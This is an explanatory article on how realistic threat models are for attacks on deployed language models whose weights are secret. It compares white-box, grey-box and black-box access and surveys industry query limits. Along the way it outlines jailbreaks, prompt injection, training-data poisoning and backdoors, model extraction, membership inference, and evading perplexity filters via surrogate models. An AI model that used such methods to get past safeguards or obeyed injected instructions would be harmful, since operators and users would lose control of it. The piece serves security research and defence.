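# How realistic are threat models for attacks on deployed language models when the attacker cannot see the weights?

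## What a threat model is and what an attacker may know

A threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and of the resources the attacker has. Engineers write one before they judge a system's security, because a system that is safe against a curious customer may be vulnerable to a former employee. For language models, the attacker's knowledge causes the most argument. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the inner workings of their leading models secret and sell access over the internet, but much of the research on attacking machine learning has assumed that the attacker has a complete copy of the model.

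### Inside and around a hosted model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(z_i), where z_i is its logit, divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over the whole vocabulary. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete. A token's log-probability (the logarithm of its probability) differs from its logit by an amount that is the same for every token at that position, so anyone who can read the complete list of log-probabilities knows almost as much as someone who can read the logits.

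The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that determine the scores. A large model has billions of them. The developer sets them by training the model, first on huge quantities of text and then, in a stage called fine-tuning, on smaller sets of chosen examples. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone can download these open-weight models. The owner of a proprietary model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers' software sends text to an application programming interface (API) and gets text back.

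A customer of a deployed language model interacts with a system that includes more than the weights. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, describes developer instructions that the model should follow "regardless of messages sent by the user", usually known as the system prompt. A developer can also list tools that the model may call, such as a database search, and turn on a second model that scores or blocks inputs and outputs. OpenAI's own content filters can remove part of a reply. Many applications also fetch documents when a request arrives and add them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation.

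A hypothetical firm sells accounting software and receives several thousand customer messages a week. The assistant it built on a proprietary model reads each support ticket, assigns it to one of twelve categories, marks it if it is urgent and drafts a reply. The system prompt contains the categories and the refund rules. The assistant can also search the help pages and old tickets, and issue small refunds without approval. Every few months, the firm fine-tunes the model through the provider's API on recent tickets and the categories staff gave them.

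### Goal, knowledge, capability, resources

An attacker of this assistant could be a dishonest customer who wants a refund that the rules forbid, a competitor who wants the system prompt or the customer list, or a vandal who wants to jam the queue. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for NIST, the US standards agency, sorts such goals by what the attacker breaks: the availability of the service, the integrity of its output, or the privacy of its data and of the model itself. For models that generate content, it adds a fourth goal, getting around the owner's restrictions on use.

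Capability is what the attacker can access or alter. Our customer can submit tickets and read the answers. Someone else might be able to edit a web page that the assistant retrieves, or slip examples into the data for the next round of fine-tuning. Resources are money, time, computing power and, above all, the query budget, which is the number of inputs an attacker can send before something stops them. *SoK* (Suya, Suri et al., 2023), a survey of attacks on image classifiers, points out that the limit may be a rate limit, the price of the queries or the attacker's wish not to look suspicious. The need to avoid suspicion is a real constraint on attacks against hosted models. OpenAI, for example, offers developers a field for a stable identifier for each end user, to help detect people who break its usage policies.

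*Just Ask* (2026), a study of how to extract system prompts, gives a threat model with most of these entries filled in. The attacker's goal is to recover the content of the system prompt. At the start, the attacker knows only that a language model sits behind a chat API, and knows nothing about the prompt, the underlying architecture or the defences. The attacker can send any text and read the replies, within practical limits of rate and cost. A finding may no longer hold if any one entry changes, so a success rate quoted without its threat model is close to meaningless.

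### White, black and grey boxes

An attacker's knowledge is usually labelled by a colour. In the NIST terminology of March 2025, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including the training data, the architecture, the hyperparameters (the settings of the training run) and, for generative models, the weights. Vassilev and colleagues concede that this is a very strong assumption, but say the main reason to study it is to test a system and its possible defences against the worst-case adversary. Their definition also includes adaptive attackers, who know which defences are in place and plan around them.

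A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query the model. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks "the most practical" because they need no inside knowledge and go through interfaces that exist for normal use. This describes how easily an attacker can get started, which does not settle researchers' dispute over which attacker a defender should test against.

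Everything in between is grey-box. The attacker may know the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data, or may have data distributed identically to the training data. Taken literally, this category includes most of the people who might attack the ticket assistant. A former support agent who remembers the refund rules and has kept some old tickets is a grey-box attacker, despite having no more access to the weights than a stranger. Formal work still tends to skip the category. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, include grey-box attacks in their taxonomy but leave them out of the mathematical games that define security.

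### Why the weights matter: gradients

Suppose the dishonest customer wants the assistant to mark a routine ticket as urgent. The model represents the ticket as a long list of numbers and uses all of them to compute a score for "urgent". The gradient is a list of the same length that gives, for each of those numbers, how fast the score would rise if the number increased slightly. An attacker who has the gradient therefore knows which small changes would raise the score fastest. An attacker who lacks it has to find useful changes by trial and error.

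A toy model shows how the gradient depends on the weights. Let the score be s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where the x's are the input and the w's are the weights. If x₁ goes up by one, s goes up by w₁, and likewise for x₂, so the gradient is (w₁, w₂), which is just the weights. A real language model passes its input through many layers, and the chain rule of calculus gives the gradient as a product with one factor for each layer. Each factor depends on that layer's weights and on the values passing through it. An attacker needs the weights to compute this product, and with them can do so exactly in a single backward pass through the model.

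An attacker who cannot see the weights can still estimate the gradient by raising x₁ by a small amount h, querying the model again and dividing the change in the score by h. In its simplest form, this method takes one extra query for every input number, and it works only if the interface returns scores. Vassilev and colleagues call attacks that use such feedback score-based, and attacks that see only the final label decision-based. A typical decision-based attack starts from an input that already gets the wanted label and moves along the boundary where the label flips. They report that recent black-box techniques can fool classifiers, typically with fewer than 1,000 queries. Sending that many queries is easy through an open API, but staff at an accounting firm would notice a thousand odd support tickets from one customer.

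Text is also harder to attack because an API accepts tokens, not the numbers into which the model converts them. An outsider can swap one word for another but cannot make slight changes to those numbers. The attacker can instead compute gradients on an open-weight surrogate model, prepare the attack there and hope that it transfers to the target.

### Four grades of black-box access

How well these attacks work depends on what the interface returns, and "black-box" covers interfaces that return several quite different kinds of feedback. Suya and colleagues graded the feedback from image classifiers, and their scale also works for language models with small changes.

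| What the attacker sees | What it permits | In the ticket example |
|---|---|---|
| A score for every possible output | Fine-grained estimates of how each change moves the result | A test page that displays the confidence for all twelve categories |
| The top scores only | The same, as long as the output of interest is near the top | A developer whose API returns the likeliest tokens |
| Text or a label only | Trial and error on the finished answer | A customer who reads the reply |
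| No reply at all | No feedback; the attack has to work unseen | A customer whose ticket goes silently into a queue |

Researchers use "black-box" for more than one level of access. In *TASO* (2025), a paper on jailbreaks, the black-box attacker receives log-probabilities for the top tokens, up to 20 for OpenAI's models. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), the black-box attacker sees only text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreaks, explicitly allows the black-box attacker to use surrogate models too, but rules out "pre-filling", in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer. Two success rates "in the black-box setting" may therefore describe attackers with very different access and tools.

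Which row describes a proprietary model depends on the provider and the date. OpenAI documents log-probabilities for at most 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, and warns that support for parameters differs between models, particularly the newer ones that reason before they answer. A thread on its developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reproduces an error message for the GPT-5 series, according to which reasoning models do not support the feature. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*, announced in July 2025 that developers could now see scores for the chosen token and its top alternatives. When J_Kvt later asked on Google's forum where the scores had gone, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, the reply was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return them. Anthropic's documentation for customers who reach Claude through OpenAI's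 software library lists the log-probability field as "always empty". Text-only access therefore looks like the ordinary case for new models, and a study that gives its attacker log-probabilities seems to describe a shrinking set of targets.

Vassilev and colleagues point out that query access also differs in how much the customer can steer the output, for instance by setting how randomly the model chooses tokens or by adding a bias to the logits of particular tokens. Researchers have taken measurements on commercial interfaces and found that such controls can reveal more information than they appear to.

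The attacker's position matters as much as the provider's settings. The firm's developers see whatever the API returns, while a customer sees a drafted reply, perhaps edited by staff. But a customer who finds out which model the firm uses can open an account with the same provider and practise attacks there, with better feedback and nobody at the firm watching. The practice account lacks the firm's system prompt, filters, tools and fine-tuning.

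### Knowing the model, the system or the data

A single label such as "black-box" is too coarse to describe what an attacker knows. Villa and colleagues divide the attacker's information by whether it concerns the model, the system or the training data. For a deployed assistant, it helps to read "training data" as the data of the task, because an attacker may know something about the provider's training corpus and nothing about the firm's tickets, or the reverse.

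An attacker's knowledge of the model can range from its name to its architecture to its full weights. Knowledge of the system covers the prompt, the filters, the tools and details such as the refund limit. Knowledge of the task's data covers what tickets look like, which categories exist, how often each occurs and which answers staff count as correct. Statisticians call that pattern a data distribution.

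An attacker can easily have one of these without the other. If the firm moved to an open-weight model, any stranger could download the original weights but would still know nothing about the refund limit. The former support agent has years of tickets and the house rules, but not the weights. A rival that sells similar software has its own archive of much the same complaints, in different proportions and under different headings.

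Suya and colleagues also grade this last kind of knowledge, by whether the attacker's auxiliary data overlaps with the target's data not at all, partly or completely, in its inputs or its labels, and by whether there is enough of it to train a useful model. This matters because an attacker with plenty of well-matched data can train a surrogate that is likely to make the same mistakes as the target. They consider the most realistic attacker on a classification task to be one who has a lot of somewhat similar data but cannot draw from the target's own distribution. The rival firm fits that description well. A complete outsider fits it less well, because the survey is about photographs, which are easy to find on the web, while support tickets are mostly in private archives. Anyone can have a language model write thousands of plausible tickets, but the proportions of different kinds of ticket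 may not match those in the target's data.

### What each kind of attack requires

A jailbreak is an input that a user gives a model to make it produce output its developer forbids. The user needs only query access. Access to the weights helps, because gradients can guide the search for a working input, but many jailbreaks are ordinary prose that people found by trial and error.

In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, turning the model against its user or operator. NIST calls this indirect prompt injection, as distinct from direct prompt injection, in which the user is the attacker. The attacker needs a place to put the text, but does not need access to the model or a visible reply. Vassilev and colleagues explain that the weakness exists because language models do not receive data and instructions through separate channels. The ticket assistant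 is badly exposed because its whole job is to read text from strangers and it can issue refunds.

Data poisoning means planting examples in the training data to change how the model behaves. Villa and colleagues note that the attacker needs no knowledge of the model's internals, only some idea of which data the developer will use. They class the poisoner as part of the supply chain. At our firm, the supply chain includes customers because we train models on their tickets, though a poisoner would also have to get past the staff who assign the ticket categories.

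Model extraction uses queries to recover information about the model itself. The grade of access matters a great deal here, because every score the model returns is a measurement of something the weights produced. Vassilev and colleagues cite results that exact extraction is impossible and that extracting even a functionally equivalent copy is, in general, computationally infeasible. Researchers have, however, recovered parts of production models. Such extraction is often a step towards another attack, because each recovered part moves the attacker from black-box towards grey-box access.

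Privacy attacks target the data, and *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (Smith, Shamsabadi et al., 2023) divides them into extracting training text word for word, deducing sensitive attributes, and membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in the training set. The simplest membership test uses the loss L(x; M), which is low when model M gives high probability to the tokens of text x. If the loss is below a threshold, the attacker concludes that x was in the training data. On language models this does little better than guessing, because short or repetitive sentences get a low loss whether or not they were in the training data. A better test uses the difference L(x; M) − L(x; M_ref), where M_ref is a reference model that the attacker has trained on similar data.

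Smith and colleagues classify both tests as black-box, and neither uses the weights. But their black-box attacker can obtain or estimate probabilities, which a text-only interface does not provide, and the better test also requires data similar to the target's. The former support agent, with a folder of old tickets and an API that returned log-probabilities, could run the better test on the firm's model. A customer who only reads replies has neither the probabilities nor the data.

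## Arguments for and against assuming an attacker who has the weights

Nearly everyone who might attack a product built on a proprietary model lacks the model's weights, including the customer and the former support agent. Yet for about a decade, researchers mostly tested defences against an attacker who had them. They had good reasons, but now disagree about whether those reasons hold for models that nobody outside the developer can inspect.

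### Doubts about the white-box attacker

White-box testing, in which the attacker has the weights, became standard in research on image classifiers. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) explain in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that it allows the strongest attacks, and that it spread because researchers published their models and defences for anyone to test.

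In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) recommended testing language models against a grey-box attacker, who cannot access the model's parameters or key parts of the defence, such as a moderation model. They called white-box robustness "only an aspirational goal" and favoured the weaker attacker because ChatGPT's parameters were secret. They also saw little point in the white-box scenario for models with public weights, because many of those had no safety training to defeat, and an attacker who has the weights can remove such training by fine-tuning, without needing a clever prompt.

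Experiments by Jain and colleagues suggest that full access to the weights helps an attacker less with text than with images. They tested an attack published the same year by Zou and colleagues, in which an optimiser uses gradients to choose a 20-token string that stops a model from refusing. The attack needed 513,000 model evaluations across two open models, and Jain and colleagues estimated that such attacks take five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on images. Because the strings are gibberish, they also tried a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. The filter averages −log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) over the tokens and blocks any text whose average is too high, and it caught practically every string.

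Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and had the optimiser aim for both fluent text and a successful jailbreak, but it could not achieve both. At the strongest fluency setting at which the attack still worked, about a fifth of the strings got past a stricter filter that scores the text in short windows. Among strings of ten tokens, 32% got past. With images, they would have expected an optimiser to meet both aims quickly. The filter also flagged about one harmless request in ten, so it was not a complete defence.

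In *Position*, a paper on the lack of progress in this field, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) still describe optimisation over text as close to random search. The optimiser must choose among discrete tokens, and no formula defines "harmful", so it optimises for a proxy, such as a reply that opens with agreement. They conclude that the best attacks often come from human experts. They support this mostly with studies from 2023 and 2024, so their conclusion is weaker evidence about the end of 2026.

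If Schwinn and colleagues are right, the white-box assumption has lost much of its original justification. White-box attacks generally broke undefended image classifiers completely. Schwinn and colleagues report that automated attacks on language models typically succeed considerably less than 100% of the time, even when there is no defence. A language model may therefore pass a white-box test only because the attack was poor.

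Assuming an attacker who has the weights is even less realistic for deployed models because, as Rando and colleagues point out, developers update many proprietary models without announcing it. Someone who managed to copy the ticket assistant's model in March might find a different model answering tickets in June, with a new filter in front of it.

Full knowledge of a system also does not guarantee quick success. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had complete access to deployed machine-learning products with millions of users. They found that even attackers who knew every software component and the model's parameters seldom succeeded at the first attempt. Many of the vulnerabilities came from the ordinary program logic that combined the outputs of several models. These products predate today's assistants, but the ticket assistant also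 has such logic, for instance in the code that decides when a refund needs approval. An outsider could find a mistake there without knowing the weights.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

The traditional argument for assuming that the attacker has the weights is that a defence should not depend on the attacker's ignorance. This idea comes from military telegraphy. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use for years. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. The third is that the correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it at will. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, gives the modern version, which is that the security of a cipher must lie only in the choice of its keys and that designers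 should treat everything else as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

Kerckhoffs based his argument more on military practice than on mathematics. By "secrecy" he meant the secrecy of a system's material parts, such as tables, dictionaries and machines. Many people have to hold these, and any battle involving one of those people could compromise the system, even if every clerk is honest. For this reason alone he wanted the French army to give up its code dictionary.

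Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) applied the principle to machine learning in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They consider it unreasonable to assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, even when the attacker has only black-box access to the model. They also see no reason to study an attacker who is unaware of the defence. Experience supports them, as Schwinn and colleagues count more than 50 defences from leading conferences that later researchers got around by adapting their attacks.

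Strictly, the principle supports a weaker assumption than the white-box one, namely that the attacker knows about the perplexity filter and how such filters work. It doesn't imply that the attacker has the weights, because it lets the defender keep a key secret.

In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) accept that a well-built system may be harder to attack if its design is also secret, since attackers first have to work out how it functions. They object to secrecy as the main protection, because it creates a false sense of security and indirectly weakens the system over time. For a proprietary model, the secrecy of the weights can fairly count as one obstacle among several, but a provider that counted it as the main one would be making the mistake that Kerckhoffs warned about.

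### Whether weights count as a key

Weights resemble a cryptographic key because they are a list of secret numbers, and a developer could publish the training method without revealing them. But they also resemble a design, because they determine everything the model does. According to Carlini and colleagues, a secret is legitimate only if the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker who can query the system cannot extract any information about it.

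The weights fail the first test because they are hard to replace. An administrator can change a password in a minute, but new weights require a new training run, which can cost millions of dollars for a large model, as Rando and colleagues note. A new cipher key makes the old one worthless, but leaked weights may still help an attacker after the model is replaced, because a new model trained on similar data is likely to share some of the old one's weaknesses. Attacks that transfer between models depend on this kind of similarity. The requirement that matters most here is that users can replace the key, and Gantmann and Akhawe remark in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people who cite Kerckhoffs often forget it.

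The second test gives a less clear result. Every reply depends on the weights and so carries some information about them, which means that the test, read literally, rules weights out. In practice, researchers have recovered a small part of a model, but a customer who did the same would still be far from having a copy.

The weights are also hard to keep secret because many people and machines handle them. Saltzer and Schroeder, in a 1975 design principle quoted in the blog post *Friday Star Wars*, wanted protection to rest on "specific, more easily protected, keys or passwords". The weights have to be present, in some form, wherever the model runs, so they are closer to the French army's code dictionary, which was bulky, shared and slow to replace. Under this principle, a developer should not let safety depend on keeping the weights secret. This is design advice and does not imply that any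 particular attacker has the weights. Much of the disagreement over white-box testing comes from treating it as a forecast.

*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) describes a design in which anyone can download the weights, but certain abilities appear only when a secret key rearranges parts of the network. The experiments covered models of 180 million and 650 million parameters, which are very small by current standards. The design has no cryptographic proof of security, and training the private abilities can leave statistical traces in the released weights.

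Operators can apply the principle more easily in the software around the model. Suppose the accounting firm's refund system rejects any payment above a fixed limit, whatever the assistant requests. An attacker who knew the weights, the system prompt and the limit still could not get a larger refund through the assistant. If the limit is only an instruction in the system prompt, the firm depends on the model to follow it under attack.

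No language model yet meets the standard that Kerckhoffs set for ciphers. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may generally be harder to attack, but find that most can still produce harmful output under attack and that worst-case security has barely improved. Practically every model would therefore fail a requirement to withstand an attacker who has the weights, so the requirement would not help a firm choose between two models.

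### Theft and insiders

An attacker might also steal the weights, or work for a company that has them. Kerckhoffs describes a similar theft during Napoleon's war in Spain, when a Spaniard stole Marshal Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) names the image generator Stable Diffusion as a model that leaked. A large model's size offers only modest protection, because 100 billion parameters at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

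How a thief would use the weights depends on the thief's goal. If the thief wants forbidden output, Jain and colleagues' point about fine-tuning applies: the thief can train the safeguards away on a private copy and does not need a jailbreak. The developer would need to protect its servers and check its staff, because making the model more resistant to prompts would not help in this case.

An attacker who steals a model's weights cannot fine-tune the copy running in someone else's system, such as one that answers an accounting firm's tickets. But the stolen copy would provide exact gradients and unlimited queries for developing an attack on that system, which a practice account with the provider would not. White-box robustness would be valuable against this attacker. However, Evtimov and colleagues recommend weighing what an attacker stands to gain against the resources an attack takes. Anyone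 able to steal a leading laboratory's weights has more profitable uses for them than getting small refunds on accounting software. The scenario is more plausible for a target such as a bank or a government agency.

### Testing for the worst case

One argument for white-box testing holds even if no real attacker has the weights. Carlini and colleagues list defence against real attackers as just one reason to study attacks, and learning how badly a system can fail as another. They imagine a system that fails on one in a billion inputs. A million random tests would find a failure with probability 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000, just under 0.1%. At 5,000 tickets a week, the accounting firm's assistant would take almost four years to process a million. Someone who deliberately searches for failures may find one much sooner.

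Schwinn and colleagues express the worst case as a formula:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), over all x̃ in C(x)

Here f(x) is the model's output for an input x, C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may send, and d measures the distance between two outputs. Suppose a routine ticket gets an urgency score of 0.10 and a tester finds a rewording that scores 0.70, so the worst-case change is at least 0.60. A second tester, who has the gradients, finds a wording that scores 0.95, which raises the lower bound to 0.85. Neither tester can rule out a larger change, because that requires a mathematically proven upper bound, and the available methods for proving one have not scaled to large language models.

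The formula does not include the attacker's knowledge. If two attackers can both send only text, C(x) and the worst case are the same for both. Knowing the weights changes only how quickly an attacker finds the damaging inputs. Hall and colleagues similarly argue that a vulnerability in software is the flaw in the system, not the particular attack that somebody found. An outsider could, in principle, type by chance the same string that a tester finds with gradients.

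An outsider could in principle enter any string that works, but won't find a particular one by luck. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token strings. The practical risk depends on how many strings work and whether an outsider has some way of searching for them. A white-box test shows that a weakness exists, but gives little indication of how hard it would be to find without the weights.

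If a model withstands a thorough search by an attacker with full knowledge, it should also withstand attackers who know less, but an attack that succeeds with access to the weights may not work without it. This is especially true of attacks that change the model's internal values or its weights, since a customer who can only send text cannot change either.

### Models whose weights are public

A white-box attacker is realistic for open-weight models because anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall the copies. *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs* (2026) assumes such an attacker. An operator puts a four-digit PIN in a model's system prompt and tells the model not to reveal it. The attacker knows the weights, the format of the PIN and at least a close approximation of the prompt template, and sees the model's answers to a harmless request. The main test model,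 Qwen3-8B, is open-weight. Only the PIN is secret, which matches Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if the attacker knows everything except the key.

Products built on open-weight models are exposed in this way to different degrees. If the accounting firm ran an unmodified open model, an attacker who identified it would have the exact weights. If the firm had fine-tuned the model on its own tickets, the attacker would have only the original weights, which is grey-box knowledge. The original may still be similar enough to the deployed model to be worth practising attacks on.

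Public weights also affect the security of proprietary models, because attackers can use open models as surrogates. At the end of 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best released proprietary models by some months. The leading laboratories also have stronger, unreleased models. In 2025, Schwinn and colleagues expected progress in open models to gradually reduce the need to test proprietary ones, but conceded that research on open models may always lag behind.

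A surrogate does not need to be as capable as its target, as long as it fails on the same inputs. The attack that Jain and colleagues tested used two open models with about seven billion parameters each. Casper and colleagues nevertheless rank attacks developed on open models among the most effective against GPT-4 and Claude 2, the leading proprietary models of 2023. A lag of some months between open and proprietary models is therefore unlikely to rule out transfer by itself.

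The lag matters more when the proprietary model has something that the surrogate lacks. An attacker cannot rehearse an attack on an ability that no open model has yet, but with a lag of months, the wait is short. New safeguards may be a bigger obstacle. According to Schwinn and colleagues, developers made some proprietary models resistant to the transferred attacks shortly after Zou and colleagues published them. After such a change, a surrogate that matched the target well a month earlier may be a poor guide to it, even if the two are equally capable. Firms that stay on an old proprietary model lose this advantage, and attackers may by then be able to download a stronger model.

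### What the evaluator should be able to see

Casper and colleagues argue that testers, whose job is to find problems before attackers do, need to see the weights even if outsiders cannot. In their view, white-box audits are more useful for finding problems even when customers will only ever have black-box access to the system.

One reason to assume an attacker has the weights is that there are too many possible inputs to test. An auditor who can only send queries has to guess which ones matter, and no finite number of answers can guarantee, without further assumptions, that the model has no failures. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that a person is unlikely to think of, such as strings of gibberish. They can also fine-tune the model to look for dangerous abilities that safety training has only suppressed, or alter its internal values to see how close it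 is to failing.

Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with flattery. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adapts its answers to the user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can collect examples and judge whether they look suspicious. Access to the model's internal values would also let the auditor train a classifier to detect the user's politics from those values. If no classifier succeeded, that would be stronger evidence that the model will not flatter users in this way.

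They also want auditors to have "outside-the-box" access, meaning documentation, training data, source code and the results of internal tests. At the accounting firm, this would include the list of filters and the rules for refunds. Evtimov and colleagues used this kind of access to find flaws in program logic, so for a finished product it may be as useful as the weights.

It can make sense to give an auditor the weights even if attackers don't have them. An auditor has a few weeks and a fixed budget, while outsiders can keep trying for as long as the product is on sale. Access to the weights partly makes up for that difference. To estimate risk from the findings, the auditor then has to send each damaging input through the public interface with every filter switched on. If an input still works, it is a current vulnerability, and the auditor needs to estimate how many queries an outsider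 would need to find it. Inputs that work only on the unfiltered model show what could get through if the filters fail.

A practising auditor argues in mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that audits don't need more than black-box access, because they should establish whether a system harms people and leave the engineers who fix it to explain why. This auditor works from all the historical data available, which shows how the system treated real people. The argument is persuasive for a hiring tool that may discriminate, where the harm shows up in past decisions. It is less persuasive for security, because historical data contains few traces of attacks that nobody has tried yet. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and says that whether more is needed depends on the context. Black-box audits also avoid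 some of the risks of stronger access.

The main risk of a white-box audit is that it could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues propose that auditors run their tests on the developer's servers, through an interface that allows white-box methods but prevents copying the weights. They admit that such an interface is hard to design, since an auditor could reconstruct the weights from certain intermediate results. Auditors could instead work on the developer's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear facilities, under confidentiality rules like those in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues think such measures could reduce the risk to about the level posed by the developer's own employees.

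### Results that nobody can repeat

A different problem with testing the products people use is that closed systems can change without notice. Rando and colleagues object that nobody can then confirm an earlier result or compare two defences fairly. Researchers may not know which version they tested, or whether the model or a filter produced the refusal. For example, outsiders could see that the transferred attacks of 2023 had stopped working on some proprietary models but, as Schwinn and colleagues observe, could not tell whether the developers had made the models more robust or had merely hidden the weakness. For some kinds of attack, researchers also no longer have a clean set of test data.

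Updates to deployed models weaken black-box studies more as science than as evidence about risk. A customer can learn something about the risk in a given week from a success rate measured that week, and real attackers face the same updates. But that rate is a poor basis for comparing defences, because the system may have changed between tests.

Schwinn and colleagues want developers to offer research interfaces that keep a model version unchanged for a guaranteed period. They also want academics to work more on open models and on narrower problems with a clear measure of success. One suggestion is a model that reveals a key only when it receives a particular hidden input. Researchers would know in advance that a successful attack exists, so failing to find it would reveal a weakness in the search method.

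Rando and colleagues acknowledge that simplified tests leave out the filters and account monitoring that real attackers face, and that people have found weaknesses in leading models by rewording forbidden requests after automated attacks had missed them. They accept both simplified tests and attacks on live products, but want each paper to state its purpose. A demonstration on a live product can be valuable when the potential harm is clear and immediate, even if nobody can measure that harm precisely. A paper that aims at scientific understanding should pick a formal problem narrow enough for other researchers to repeat the test.

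## Surveys of companies and of published research

Companies can partly answer how often a real attacker has the access that researchers assume. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) put the question to people who work with AI in industry. Between April and July 2023, 271 of them filled in an anonymous questionnaire, and just over half had models in production.

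Grosse and colleagues compared the answers with what researchers assume about six widely studied attacks: data poisoning, backdoors, evasion, membership inference, property inference and model stealing (also called extraction). In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that the model misclassifies it, as when the dishonest customer rewords a routine ticket to make it look urgent. A backdoor is a form of poisoning that makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Property inference uses the weights to deduce general facts about the training data.

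### What outsiders can reach

The largest group of respondents, 32.8%, let third parties query the model and see its outputs. The next largest, 25.1%, gave them no access to the training data, inputs, weights or outputs. Another 7.4% accepted queries but did not show the outputs, as when a firm's customers submit tickets that go into a queue and never see what the model produced. Only 1.8% gave third parties access to all four.

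White-box evasion requires access to both the model and its inputs, which 4.1% of respondents, about 11 people, allowed. The conditions for black-box evasion held for 34.6%. These figures describe only access. Grosse and colleagues did not attack any of the systems, so they could not say how many of the exposed ones an attacker would have fooled.

By coincidence, the share of respondents who skipped at least one of the four access questions was also 25.1%. The two largest groups make up about 44% and 33% of the remaining 203 people.

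The survey probably understates what customers can do. It distinguished third parties, meaning anyone, from people within a company, and Grosse and colleagues counted clients as people within the company. The accounting firm could therefore have answered truthfully that third parties cannot query its ticket assistant, even though any dishonest customer can.

Respondents who knew more about security did not report tighter limits on access, and neither did those at larger companies. Grosse and colleagues suspect that the business model, the application or the industry matters more. That seems plausible, since a firm that sells predictions has to let people query its model, even if its engineers worry about attacks.

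Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models obtained from someone else, and only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. An attacker may therefore know a good deal about a company's model before querying it, especially if the original is public. An attacker could also plant a backdoor in the original model, without touching the company's own data. Of 32 papers on backdoors, 12 studied victims who fine-tune an outside model.

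### Query budgets

Grosse and colleagues concluded that researchers are often too generous to the attacker, and query budgets are one of their main examples. They compared the number of queries that companies allow with the number that published attacks need, using 11 papers on black-box evasion and 40 on model stealing.

| Queries | Respondents who allow this many | Evasion papers that need this many | Model-stealing papers that need this many |
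|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – | – |
| Under 100 | 15.5% | 2 | 5 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 | 9 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 | 16 |
| Over 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 | 10 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – | – |

Companies tended to allow no queries, very few, or an unlimited number. The attacks in most of the evasion papers needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, a range that only 4.8% of respondents chose.

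The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because a company that allows unlimited queries also allows 500. Adding up the rows shows that an attack needing 1,000 queries would fit within the limits of 24.1% of respondents, and an attack needing one query within those of 44.4%. Reducing the queries needed from 1,000 to one would therefore less than double the number of systems within reach. Grosse and colleagues make a similar point about nested query budgets and warn that a company can easily add a query limit, so a security assessment should not depend on the current setting.

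When a company builds a product on a hosted language model, its query limit also does not cover queries that an attacker sends from a practice account with the provider.

Poisoning research also often assumes more access than an attacker would have at most companies. In 13 of 16 poisoning papers and 20 of 32 backdoor papers, the attacker altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. Grosse and colleagues used the share of a company's data that came from public sources as a rough measure of what an outsider could alter, and estimated that fewer than 10.7% of respondents fell in that range. This measure overstates an attacker's access, since nobody controls all the public data that a company collects. If the accounting firm fine-tuned its model on three months of tickets (about 65,000, at 5,000 a week), an attacker would have to write 6,500 of them to control 10%.

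### What the survey could not cover

The respondents described their own systems, and some of their answers are hard to reconcile. For instance, 48.1% said third parties could not query the model, but only 36.5% said the number of possible queries was zero. Some people may have skipped the second question or had different users in mind for the second.

Grosse and colleagues recruited respondents through social media, personal contacts and online communities for AI practitioners. About three quarters of the respondents' companies had their headquarters in Europe or North America. The researchers estimate a margin of error of around 6%, which accounts for chance but not for any differences between people who answer such surveys and those who don't.

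A bigger problem with applying the survey to language models is that Grosse and colleagues did not send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with services such as ChatGPT. This excludes a company that only writes a system prompt and connects a hosted model to its website, though in 2023 it was a sensible way to find people who knew about training data and weights. Most of the six attacks also predate language models, and they do not include jailbreaks or prompt injection.

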